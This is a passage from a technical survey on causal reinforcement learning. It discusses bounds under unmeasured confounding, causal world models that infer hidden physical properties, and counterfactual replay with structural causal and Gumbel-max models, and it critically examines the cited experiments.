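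Without such help, we can only find a range for the success rate that would follow if someone imposed an action every time. Suppose the behavior policy chose the action in 80% of records, and it succeeded in 60% of those. These cases contribute 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the rate. Nobody saw what the action would have done in the other 20%. It might always have failed or always have succeeded, so the rate lies between 0.48 and 0.68. Both ends fit the log exactly, and a larger log would not narrow the range.

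The width of the range is the share of records in which the behavior policy chose a different action. For an action chosen 0.5% of the time, the range covers 99.5 percentage points. Bounds of this kind go back to the economist Charles Manski in 1990, and Namkoong and colleagues consider them too wide to show which of two actions is better. With two actions, the ranges always touch or overlap. If the behavior policy chose the first action in a share $p$ of the records, that action's lower bound can't exceed $p$. The second action's upper bound is at least $p$, because that action might have succeeded in every case where the behavior policy chose the first.

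The ranges usually get wider over many steps. Suppose that the demonstrator took the dream policy's action 80% of the time at each step, and that the action always worked when taken. The chance that the dream policy succeeds at one step is then between 0.8 and 1. The chance that it succeeds at every step is between 0.33 and 1 for five steps, and between 0.01 and 1 for twenty.

One can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influences the demonstrator. Namkoong and colleagues assume that it can multiply the odds of choosing one action over another by at most $\Gamma$. They show with a toy example that even a modest $\Gamma$ may not help if the hidden factor affects every decision. In the example, a hidden coin flip determines the outcome and the actions have no effect. With $\Gamma = 2$, the demonstrator picks action 1 about 59% of the time on heads and 41%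 on tails. Among episodes with ten choices of action 1 in a row, heads is 32 times as common as tails, so always choosing action 1 appears to succeed 97% of the time, when it actually succeeds 50% of the time.

Useful conclusions are easier to reach if the hidden factor affects only one decision. In a sepsis simulation by Namkoong and colleagues, it affected only whether patients got antibiotics on arrival. They generated the data with $\Gamma = 5$, and their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder calculation could no longer support that conclusion at 1.75. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) obtains informative bounds over infinite horizons if the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step.

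### Learning from the worst case

A range is enough to act on if one is willing to choose the policy with the best lower bound. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build Manski's reasoning into the recursion for an action's value:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a') \mid s,a\big]\Big) + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big).$$

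The first part of the lower bound uses the logged reward $\tilde r$ and the logged next states, weighted by how often the demonstrator chose $a$. The second part assigns the remaining cases the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. In a test on twelve Atari games, the demonstrator could see parts of the screen that were hidden from the learner. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the method averaged 1.04, and a standard algorithm trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.10. So a loose lower bound can still rank actions usefully. The formula favors whatever the demonstrator usually did, which helps when the demonstrator is good.

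Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a learned transition model. Their method, Causal Contrastive RL (CauCRL), is for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal. Ordinary contrastive RL trains a *critic*, a network that scores actions, to distinguish states that came later in the same recorded trajectory from unrelated states. A high score normally means that an action tends to lead to the goal, but with a confounded log it means only that the action tended to do so when the demonstrator chose it.

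The central object in CauCRL is $\mathcal{T}(s, a, a', s')$, the probability that action $a$ would have led to $s'$ on the occasions when the demonstrator chose $a'$. This probability describes all such occasions together, and a claim about one recorded episode needs stronger assumptions. The log contains these outcomes only where $a = a'$. Averaging $\mathcal{T}$ over the demonstrator's choices gives the effect of imposing $a$, and using the worst $\mathcal{T}$ that agrees with the log gives a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal, with later arrivals discounted. The proof assumes that the environment draws the hidden factor independently at each step. For continuous actions, Huang and colleagues also assume that similar states and actions have similar consequences (*Lipschitz continuity*), which limits how much the result of an untried action can differ from that of a similar action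 the demonstrator took.

The algorithm first fits a model of the demonstrator's choices. It then trains the transition model to predict the recorded next state when the evaluated action matches the demonstrator's, and otherwise a state from a separate pool of bad behavior, such as a cell of lava. Rollouts start from a recorded state and action. At every step, the algorithm samples what the demonstrator would have done and feeds this and the learner's action to the transition model, which predicts the next state. The critic learns from these rollouts instead of the recorded futures, and the policy learns to choose actions the critic scores highly while staying near the recorded ones. The policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

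All three test environments offer a risky shortcut and a safe detour, and only the demonstrator can see the danger.

- In Windy Corridor, a grid world, the shortcut takes about 13 steps and has six positions where a south wind, with a 10% chance at each step, blows the agent into lava. The detour takes about 39. Of 1,000 demonstrations, 952 used the shortcut, and all reached the goal.
- In PointMaze, the shortcut crosses three swamp cells, each of which traps the agent with probability 0.3.
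- In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot may pass through two zones of falling rock, each active in 40% of episodes.

The table shows success rates averaged over five training runs. The baselines are standard contrastive RL, GCBC (an imitation method), and GCIQL and HIQL (offline methods that estimate values).

| Method | Windy Corridor | PointMaze | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauCRL | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.815 |
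| Contrastive RL | 0.513 | 0.347 | 0.629 |
| GCBC | 0.586 | 0.347 | 0.498 |
| GCIQL | 0.513 | 0.347 | 0.616 |
| HIQL | 0.513 | 0.176 | 0.409 |

In the first two environments, most baselines scored close to the probability of surviving the shortcut blind, about $0.9^6 = 0.53$ and $0.7^3 = 0.34$. CauCRL always took the detour. The PointMaze log mixed 4,800 expert episodes, 1,200 episodes for uniform coverage and 600 from a "blind" demonstrator. The baselines trained on the whole log, including its 1,451 failures, but contrastive RL, GCBC and GCIQL still never took the detour.

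The AntMaze comparison is harder to interpret. CauCRL's transition model also learned from 300 episodes in which the experimenters overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and a rock hit the robot. The baselines had no such data, so part of CauCRL's 0.186 gain over contrastive RL may come from the extra episodes. These episodes are also interventions, which a hospital working from old records couldn't add. The rockfall schedule is fixed at the start of each episode, which violates the assumption that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step. Results also varied between runs, and one GCIQL run reached 0.913, higher than every CauCRL run.

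Without the added assumptions, a learner in Windy Corridor would choose the shortcut. Only 48 of the 1,000 demonstrators set off toward the detour, so the bare bound would treat about 95% of that first move's outcome as unknown and assume the worst. The detour's lower bound would then be at most 0.05, against roughly 0.5 for the shortcut. CauCRL's model avoids this because its design assumes that turning has a fixed result and that a forward move ends within a few cells of where it normally would. The theorem's lower bound applies to the exact worst case, which the trained network only approximates. The method's pessimism could also make it needlessly take 39 steps instead of 13 in a corridor where the demonstrator paused for some harmless reason.

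*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also picks the policy with the best worst case over a set of learned models, but its set shrinks with more data. Its assumptions make the true model identifiable, and the set contains the models still consistent with a finite log. CauCRL's set would remain just as large with an infinite log. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* recommends using both conservative objectives, for gaps in coverage, and causal adjustment, for confounding.

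If the learner can later act in the real environment, the upper end of the range is also useful. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) computes upper bounds on the value of each state from a confounded log and uses them to guide online learning. An overestimate does less damage online because the learner will discover it by trying the action.

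## How does a causal world model infer hidden properties and predict an altered scene?

CauCRL guards against a hidden factor without estimating it. If the factor lasts, as a box's weight does, a model can estimate it directly from a recording of how the box moved. If a hard push moved one of the warehouse boxes 10 cm instead of 40, the box is heavy, and the same push from any other spot on the floor would also have moved it 10 cm. A model that doesn't use the recording can only predict the average of 25 cm.

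In 2020, Li and colleagues built a neural network on this reasoning and named it a causal world model (CWM).

### One recording and one altered picture

The hidden constant $u$ affects every transition and stands for everything that stays fixed during an episode but doesn't show in a still image, such as masses, friction coefficients and the direction of gravity. Given a recording that passes through state $s^t$, the model has to predict what would have followed if that state had been $\bar s$ instead, written $do(s^t = \bar s)$. This is a counterfactual in the strict sense, and Pearl's procedure for answering it is to infer $u$ from what happened, make the change, and work out the consequences with $u$ held fixed.

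*CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark for this task, with about 300,000 simulated experiments involving block towers, bouncing balls and collisions. Each experiment consists of two six-second videos. The second has the same objects with the same hidden values, but one object starts somewhere else or is missing. Each ball, for example, has a mass of 1 or 10 and a friction coefficient of 0.5 or 1, and neither can be inferred from its appearance. A model receives the first video and the opening frame of the second, and predicts the rest of the second. For every setup, at least two combinations of hidden values lead to clearly different motion, so the opening frame alone is not enough to make the prediction.

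### From pictures to a rollout

The first part of the CWM is an encoder that turns each image into a few numbers per object. Li and colleagues shrink the image to 50 × 50 pixels, and a convolutional network turns it into $K$ maps, one per object "slot". A second network compresses each map into four numbers. Nobody labels the objects, so a slot comes to represent a ball only if that helps prediction.

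A graph network then predicts how these numbers change in one time step. For each pair of objects, it computes a vector that represents their interaction, such as a collision. It adds up the vectors for each object and uses the total to calculate a change $\Delta s_k$, which the model adds to the object's current numbers $s_k$.

A recurrent network estimates $u$ by processing the object's states over the whole recording, one step at a time. Its final internal state, a list of 32 numbers, is the estimate $\hat u_k$ for object $k$. To predict the altered scene, the model encodes the altered picture, joins $\hat u_k$ to each object's four numbers, and repeatedly applies the graph network to its own output. The estimate stays the same throughout the rollout.

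Many world models learn by reconstructing images, which gives little weight to small objects that matter a lot, such as a bullet in an Atari game. Li and colleagues therefore measure errors between the encoded states:

$$\mathcal{L} = H + \max(0,\ \gamma - \tilde H), \qquad H = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k d\big(s^t_k + \Delta s^t_k,\ s^{t+1}_k\big), \qquad \tilde H = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k d\big(\tilde s^t_k,\ s^{t+1}_k\big).$$

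Here $d$ is a squared distance, and $\tilde s^t$ is the encoding of a random image from the data. The first term pulls the prediction toward the true next state. With only that term, the encoder could give every image the same code, making the predictions perfect but useless. The second term, a *hinge loss*, penalizes the model whenever $d$ between a random image's code and the next state is less than the margin $\gamma$, which is 1 in the experiments.

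If the model were trained to predict the same video that the recurrent network processes, the 32 numbers could store the balls' later positions and contain nothing about mass. Predicting the second video of a pair removes this shortcut, because its later frames are not part of the input. Ordinary logs don't contain such pairs. To create one, someone has to return the same objects to their starting positions, change one thing and release them again.

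### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that $u$ blocks every backdoor path from $s^t$ to $s^{t+1}$ and that no backdoor path links $s^t$ to the image. It adds that some estimator $\hat u(s^t)$ converges to $u$, and concludes that the result of the intervention is identifiable. In terms of states, the formula is

$$p\big(s^{t+1} \mid do(s^t = \bar s)\big) = \int p\big(s^{t+1} \mid s^t = \bar s,\ \hat u = u\big)\, p(\hat u = u)\, du.$$

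This is backdoor adjustment with an estimate in place of a recorded confounder.

The estimator $\hat u(s^t)$ is a function of a single state, but Li and colleagues write that quantities like mass "cannot be uniquely estimated from a single time step". If a single state did reveal $u$, as the theorem supposes, overlap would be violated. For example, if all the heavy boxes stood on the left of the warehouse and all the light ones on the right, a box's position would reveal its weight. The formula depends on how a light box on the left would move, but the log would contain no such box.

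Their network avoids this because it uses the whole recording. A theorem that covered this network would have to assume that the recording contains enough motion to determine $u$, and that the log combines every value of $u$ with every kind of starting state. The first assumption can easily fail. For example, if friction slows heavy and light balls equally, the motion of two balls that never touch doesn't reveal which is heavier.

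The theorem's proof also doesn't cover predictions for a particular scene, because its formula averages over all values of $u$. For the box, the formula gives 40 cm half the time and 10 cm half the time, whereas the CWM uses its estimate of $u$ for the scene and predicts 10 cm. This step is valid in a deterministic simulator, where the full starting state and $u$ together determine what follows.

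Training also doesn't force the 32 numbers to converge to $u$, because it favors whatever information lowers the prediction error. Baradel and colleagues checked this for their own network, CoPhyNet, whose recurrent estimator Li and colleagues adopted. A simple classifier could recover both the mass and the friction of a block from the estimate about two thirds of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Li and colleagues report no such check.

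### The "doubly robust" loss

Li and colleagues also trained a variant, CRM-CWM, that is meant to correct for starting states that are rare in the data. It replaces the prediction in $H$ with

$$\hat s_{DR}^{\,t+1} = w\,\big(s^{t+1} - s^t - \Delta s^t\big) + \big(s^t + \Delta s^t\big), \qquad w = \frac{1}{p(s^0)},$$

where $p(s^0)$ is the density of the trajectory's starting state under a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data. The formula imitates the *doubly robust* estimator from statistics, which deals with outcomes that are missing for some cases. That estimator predicts the outcome for every case, then uses the cases with known outcomes to correct the predictions. It gives the right average if either the predictions or the estimated chances of observing an outcome are right.

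In CWM training no outcome is missing. Let $e = s^{t+1} - s^t - \Delta s^t$ be the ordinary prediction error. Then

$$\hat s_{DR}^{\,t+1} - s^{t+1} = w e - e = (w-1)\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \big\|\hat s_{DR}^{\,t+1} - s^{t+1}\big\|^2 = (w-1)^2\,\|e\|^2.$$

The new loss is the old one with a weight on each trajectory.

| Density of the starting state | $w$ | Weight $(w-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
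| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 81 |

A standard correction for rare starting states would multiply the squared error by $w$. The multiplier here grows with the square of $w$ for rare starts and is zero when the density is exactly 1, so the model learns nothing from its prediction errors on trajectories with that density.

The density also depends on the unit of measurement. If the starting positions along a line have a standard deviation of 0.4 meters, the density at the center is almost exactly 1, and the most typical trajectories get a weight near zero. If the positions are measured in centimeters, the same trajectories get a weight of about 9,900, and those starting two standard deviations from the center get roughly 55 times as much. If CRM-CWM predicts better than the plain CWM, it is probably because it gives extra weight to unusual starts, since the formula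 doesn't remove any bias.

### Results on bouncing balls

Li and colleagues trained their model on 700 pairs of CoPhy trajectories and tested it on 300, each 29 steps long, in scenes with two to six balls. The baseline was a conventional world model (WM) with the same encoder and graph network but no recurrent estimator. It received the original opening frame alongside the altered one instead of the recording.

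They scored the predictions by ranking. For each predicted state, they encoded the true image and a set of random images from the data, and checked whether the true one was the closest match. *Hits at rank 1* is the share of cases in which it was, and *mean reciprocal rank* also gives partial credit for second or third place. In their plots, both CWM versions beat the baseline for every number of balls. The appendix adds squared errors for example trajectories:

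| Balls | WM | CWM | CRM-CWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 0.049 | 0.033 |

These errors are hard to compare, because each model's errors are measured in its own learned space. An encoder that shrank all its codes by 30% would halve its squared errors without predicting any better. The hinge loss limits such shrinking but doesn't fix the scale. The ranking scores avoid this problem, but telling the right frame from random ones is fairly easy. A prediction can therefore rank first even with the balls noticeably out of place.

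Baradel and colleagues trained CoPhyNet on known object positions instead of images alone, so its errors can be measured in actual positions. Their main baseline, the Interaction Network, predicts from the altered scene without the recording. The table gives mean squared position errors.

| Method | Tower of three blocks | Four balls | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave objects where the altered scene puts them | 0.470 | 6.538 | 4.370 |
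| Copy the motion in the recording | 0.601 | 2.688 | 0.665 |
| Interaction Network | 0.318 | 4.785 | 0.701 |
| Interaction Network given the true hidden values | 0.296 | 2.069 | 0.332 |
| CoPhyNet | 0.294 | 1.978 | 0.173 |

The recording helps a lot with balls and collisions but only a little with towers. When 100 volunteers marked where the blocks in a tower would end up, their average error was 59 pixels with the altered picture alone and 55 after watching the recording. Both are worse than the 33-pixel error from assuming that nothing moves.

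In the collision task, CoPhyNet had about half the error of a network that received the true masses and frictions. The recording must therefore provide information beyond mass and friction, or CoPhyNet's design must be better for the task. That information could include speed, which a still picture doesn't show and which Baradel and colleagues list among the things a recording can reveal. Speed could also explain part of the CWM's advantage, because the balls start with random velocities and the baseline received only still frames. A fairer baseline would have received a few consecutive frames.

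It's also doubtful that these experiments test the removal of confounding. Once balls have been moving for a while, their positions depend on their masses, so $u$ influences both $s^t$ and $s^{t+1}$. But CoPhy changes only the opening frame, and its data are balanced so that this frame gives little information about the hidden values. An ideal model without $u$ would then predict the right average over all possible masses, as with the 25 cm for the box. The CWM adds a more specific prediction for the scene at hand. Testing deconfounding would require data in which, say, heavy balls usually start on the left.

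### Puzzles with nothing hidden

The other test measured whether an agent could use the model to solve problems. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) consists of puzzles in a simulated two-dimensional world. The agent chooses where to place a ball and how large to make it, and then the simulation runs. The agent solves the puzzle if, for example, the green ball ends up touching the blue one for three seconds. If it fails, it can try again from the same starting position.

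Li and colleagues used 70 puzzles for training and 30 for testing. For each test puzzle, every agent ranked the same 200 possible placements and tried up to 50 of them. The CWM solved more puzzles than the conventional world model and needed fewer attempts. Both did better than a Q-network, which predicts success without simulating the motion. Li and colleagues report these results as curves averaged over three training runs.

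Allowing 50 attempts out of 200 placements is generous, because if five of the placements solve a puzzle, trying them in random order finds one within 50 attempts 77% of the time. Bakhtin and colleagues had agents rank 10,000 placements, and their score gives about half its weight to the first ten attempts. Their Q-network did much better on puzzles similar to its training puzzles, scoring 77.6 out of 100 on new puzzles from familiar templates and 36.8 on puzzles from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues used 100 puzzles in total, the same number as in a single template, but they don't say how many templates these came from.

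A more basic objection is that PHYRE has no hidden constant to infer. Gravity and friction are the same in every puzzle, and according to *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020), a ball's radius determines its mass, so the mass isn't hidden. Li and colleagues attribute the CWM's advantage to deconfounding, but the advantage must come from something else, perhaps the extra network. They also don't explain which recording the recurrent network processes before the first attempt at a new puzzle.

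Neither experiment includes a policy that reacts to what happens. In CoPhy the objects move on their own, and a PHYRE agent acts once, before anything moves. The model never has to predict the effect of an action taken partway through a rollout, and the notation, which averages over actions, has no term for one. The claim that a CWM can simulate the future under "any given dream policy" is therefore almost untested. A real test would train the model on actions chosen by one policy, then compare its rollouts under a different policy with what happens when that policy acts in the same scene.

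### Poking an object before predicting it

More recent models do include actions. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a world model that predicts the next image's features from the current features and an action. It adds a single vector, the *physics descriptor*, that a second network computes from a short clip of a robot interacting with the test scene. Neither network ever receives the true physical values.

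During training, the clip and the transition to predict come from different episodes with the same physics. Like CoPhy's matched pairs, this prevents the descriptor from storing the answer, but the log only needs several episodes for each object, with no matching between them. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) groups its data similarly, with four separate episodes for each set of hidden values. A log can meet this requirement if someone recorded which robot or object appears in each episode.

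Luo and colleagues trained their model on 135 physical settings and tested it on 15 new ones in each of four simulated environments. A planner searched for a sequence of actions inside the model and then carried it out in the environment. The table shows how many of 75 tasks the planner completed.

| Environment | What varies | Base model | Base model with longer history | With physics descriptor | With true values |
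|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block) | Center of mass | 40 | 41 | 47 | 45 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | Damping of the joints | 39 | 42 | 46 | 65 |
| BeerPong (bouncing a ball into a cup) | Energy lost in the bounce | 33 | 38 | 60 | 65 |
| FetchSlide (striking a puck) | Mass, friction and air drag | 20 | 18 | 42 | 50 |

The descriptor clearly helps in BeerPong and FetchSlide. The gains in Push-T and Reacher, seven more tasks out of 75 in each, could be chance, although the predicted images improved in all four environments. In Reacher, the model with the true damping values did far better, so the descriptor misses a lot of useful information about the joints. But when the damping went beyond the training range, the version with the true values got sharply worse, while the descriptor version did not.

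Feeding the raw clip directly into the base model worked about as well for planning, with 44, 46, 62 and 41 tasks completed. The gain seems to come mainly from having the clip, and compressing it into one vector makes the predictions faster. The clip must include contact, since a robot that only waves its arm learns nothing about a block. The physics must also stay constant, which rules out conditions such as gusting wind.

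Another option is to estimate the physical values explicitly. *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) uses pretrained video models to estimate friction, elasticity and viscosity. *IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) uses three test pushes on a T-shaped block whose inertia, bounciness and friction are hidden. It calculates the probability of each combination of values from the measured motion, then summarizes the block's response to a push in eight numbers. A predictor uses these numbers to forecast video features one second after a new push.

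The test pushes lowered the forecast error on 512 new blocks by 11.6% at one stage of training and 12.8% at the end, and the error fell in all eight training runs. Jin and Chou fixed the models before generating the blocks. Their probability calculation uses the same kind of contact equations as the simulator, which would be a concern for real objects, but a predictor given the raw push measurements did about as well.

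### When the right property still gives the wrong forecast

Even giving the predictor the true physical values lowered Jin and Chou's forecast error by only 6.9% to 7.8% when the values were fed in an ordinary way. Hidden properties change the video only by changing where the block goes, so the predictor must first work out the block's future position and then what the video features look like with the block there. Adding a component for the second step roughly tripled the benefit of the true values. Better estimates of the properties could not have produced this gain, because the predictor already had the true values.

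Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested whether world models learn hidden properties without being explicitly trained to. In their simulation, a finger pushes objects that look the same but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A model that received touch readings only as input retained no readable trace of stiffness. When the model also had to predict touch, a linear readout explained about half of the variation in stiffness. Methods that rely on a prediction loss to produce an estimate of $u$ can therefore miss properties that barely affect the predicted quantities.

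Another test compared the effect of a push with that of no push. The predicted difference was scored so that 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 is the score of a model that predicts no effect. In the basic model, the readout explained 10% of the variation in mass, and the prediction error was 0.68. Additional training targets raised the readout to 48%, but the error was 0.72. Even giving the model the true values lowered the error only to 0.65. In a separate test, drag could be read almost perfectly from a model's internal state, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide farther.

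Tan and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training objective, which rewards accurate future states but does not directly reward accurate differences between actions. They froze one model and retrained only its final prediction stage. The error in the predicted effect was 0.34 when they trained this stage on future states and 0.19 when they trained it on the difference in outcome between two pushes from the same state. They could compare the two outcomes because their simulator could return to the same state and run the other push, whereas a log records only the push that somebody made.

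## Can a recorded episode be replayed with different actions?

The outcome of the push that nobody made has to come from a model, and that model must separate what the push did from what chance did. A *structural causal model* does this by writing each variable as a fixed function of its causes and a noise term. For a process with states and actions,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t),$$

where the noise $u_t$ contains all the chance in that step and doesn't depend on the action. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show that every partially observed decision process has such a form. Pearl's three-step procedure, which Li and colleagues applied to lasting properties such as mass and friction, works for this noise too: infer it from what happened, change the action, and recompute the outcome with the same noise.

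The ball's next height is $y + a + u$, where $y$ is its current height, $a$ is the force and $u$ is noise. It starts at 55, and a controller aiming for 62.5 pushes it with a force of $(62.5 - y)/15$. The next two recorded heights are 55.9 and 56.04. Without noise, the first would have been 55.5, so the noise was +0.4. The same subtraction gives −0.3 for the second step. With the same noise, a controller aiming for 70 would have first applied a force of 1, taking the ball to 55 + 1 + 0.4 = 56.4, and then a force of 0.91, taking it to 57.0. An ordinary imagined rollout draws new noise at each step, so its final height varies, with an average of 56.9.

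Buesing and colleagues prove that, if the model is right, averaging the replays over many recorded episodes gives the same distribution as rollouts from scratch. Replaying therefore doesn't improve an estimate of a policy's average return when the model is perfect. It is useful for explaining single episodes and for reducing the effect of errors in an imperfect model.

### A coin that no experiment can settle

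We could replay the ball because we knew the function $f$, but *WhatIf* proved that data can't always determine it. Suppose the outcome is heads or tails with equal chance, whether the action is 0 or 1. In one model, the noise is a fair coin flip and the outcome is the side it lands on, whatever the action. In the other, action 1 turns the coin over. Someone who chose actions at random a million times would see about half heads under each action in either model.

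Now suppose the recorded action was 0 and the coin showed heads. Action 1 would certainly have given heads in the first model and tails in the second, and a mixture of the two models can give any probability in between. The data can't settle which is right because no record contains both outcomes of a single toss, even though the actions were random and so there is no hidden confounding. Randomized actions narrow the bounds on an intervention to a single number, but the probability that action 1 would have given heads on this toss can still be anywhere from 0 to 1, however much data is collected.

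The choice of model matters a great deal for assigning blame, but makes no difference to the average result of each action. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach in care.

For two actions and two outcomes, the usual solution is to assume *monotonicity*, which means that if one action makes success at least as likely as the other on average, switching to it never turns a success into a failure. This assumption selects the model in which the coin keeps its face. It also gives the 76% chance that the car that slid through the junction would have stopped if it had braked early. Monotonicity seems reasonable for brakes, but it is harder to defend for a drug that saves many patients and kills a few who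 would have lived without it.

### The Gumbel-max model

Monotonicity doesn't cover processes with more than two possible next states. Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with four states and two actions:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the recorded action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the other action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

One way to build a structural model is to place the states' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, then draw a random number to select the state. If the recorded outcome is state 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, that interval belongs to state 3, but if we order the states 1, 2, 4, 3, it belongs to state 4. Both orders fit all possible data, so the answer depends on an arbitrary ordering of labels.

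The answer "state 3" is odd, because the other action makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. If the recorded outcome was $i$, it can change to $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities under the recorded and the new action. In the example, only state 4 qualifies, since its probability grows by a factor of 2.5. With two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

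The *Gumbel-max* model satisfies this condition. It draws a separate noise value $g_j$ for each state from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Gumbel, and the next state is the one with the highest total:

$$s' = \arg\max_j\,(\log p_j + g_j).$$

To replay a transition, one draws sets of noise values until a set produces the recorded state, then recomputes the outcome with that set and the new probabilities. In the example, the outcome stays at state 2 with probability 77% and becomes state 4 with probability 23%.

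Oberst and Sontag tested the method on 1,000 recorded patients from a simulated sepsis ward. The recorded policy was close to optimal and took diabetes into account, but they hid diabetes and blood sugar from the learned model. They then optimized a policy inside that model. The new policy wrongly appeared better than the recorded one in both ordinary rollouts and replays. This is expected from the averaging result, because replays can't correct for a variable missing from the model.

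The replayed episodes did help to find the mistake. About 10% of the patients had died in the record, but the model predicted that they would most likely have lived under the new policy. The full chart of one such patient would show that the new policy would have stopped treatment while blood sugar was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no blood-sugar variable.

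Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can test the stability assumption. Other researchers disagree about whether their model is a good default. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) defends it as the only natural choice under Thurstone's theory of decision-making. That argument suits a language model choosing its next word better than a patient's blood pressure, which doesn't result from a choice. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), Lorberbom and Maddison propose choosing a model by a measurable criterion instead of intuitive appeal. They train a broader family of models to minimize the variance of estimated treatment effects, which gives steadier estimates but no evidence about which model is true.

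In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) object to relying on any single model and show that stability still allows some odd answers. In their toy process, the recorded transition ended in state 1, although states 0 and 2 each had probability 0.3. They ask what would have happened from another starting point, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model raises the chance of state 2 to 0.65, even though state 2 could have occurred in the recorded transition and didn't.

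Their alternative is to compute the lowest and highest probability over all compatible models. Without further assumptions, the range in this example is 0 to 1. They therefore keep stability and also assume that, in the replay, a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely and the observed outcome can't become less likely. Together these assumptions give exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The intervals are usually wider, and they recommend the policy with the best worst case.

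The transition probabilities are also estimates from a finite log. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to cover this second source of error. Its method looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to the desired result under every structural model and every transition probability within the confidence intervals. A single fitted model might predict that changing one dose would have saved a patient, when other models that fit the log equally well predict that the patient would have died anyway.

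### Replaying the same puzzle

Buesing and colleagues were more interested in training policies with imperfect models than in explaining episodes. They call the noise a *scenario*, meaning everything about an episode that the agent can't influence. Their algorithm, Counterfactually-Guided Policy Search (CF-GPS), records episodes in the real environment and infers the scenario behind each one. It then runs a planner on each scenario inside the model, ten times per episode in their experiment. Finally, it trains the policy on the resulting trajectories, giving far more weight to those with high returns.

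They tested it on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each episode lasts 50 steps. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and earns another 10 for solving the puzzle. At every step, each tile has a 90% chance of looking empty whatever it contains, so the agent must piece the layout together over time.

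The researchers gave the model the true rules of the game, so it had to learn only the distribution of starting layouts. This is hard because every real layout is solvable. Layouts drawn from scratch were often unsolvable, and policies scored very differently on them than on real ones. Inferring the layout from the record of an episode played at random worked much better. The error in the estimated return fell as the model received more of the 50 steps, and a full episode gave accurate estimates for policies ranging from nearly perfect to nearly random. Reweighting the recorded returns, which needs no model, failed with a relative error above 0.8.

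Policies trained by CF-GPS also beat those trained on layouts drawn from scratch or inferred from the first observation alone. They beat a model-free algorithm given the same amount of real data too, although that comparison is uneven because the model-free algorithm didn't have the rules.

Anchoring a rollout in a real episode can reduce the error caused by a model's wrong starting assumption, and better evidence in the episode reduces it further. Suppose half of all boxes in a warehouse are heavy, but the model puts the share at 10%. Rollouts from scratch will contain 10% heavy boxes. If each recorded episode gives a clue to the box's weight that is right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance of "heavy" after a heavy clue and 1% after a light one. The replays then contain 26% heavy boxes on average. With clues that are right 99% of the time, they contain 46%.

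Anchoring can't correct a wrong rule for what an action does. The reversed ball rule, $y' = 62.5 - 14a$, also yields a noise of +0.4 for the first recorded step. Replaying that step with a force of 1 gives 48.9, but the true answer is 56.4.

CF-GPS does infer a counterfactual. The coin's ambiguity doesn't arise here because Sokoban involves no chance once the layout is fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work when chance affects every step. Buesing and colleagues also trained the inference network on recorded episodes paired with their true layouts, which a real log would rarely include. They warn that poor inference could lead the method to attribute a bad result to the agent's actions when the environment caused it, which would make the alternatives look too good. They assume no hidden confounders, so the method doesn't address logs in which the demonstrator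 reacted to something unrecorded.

### Looking back to cancel out luck

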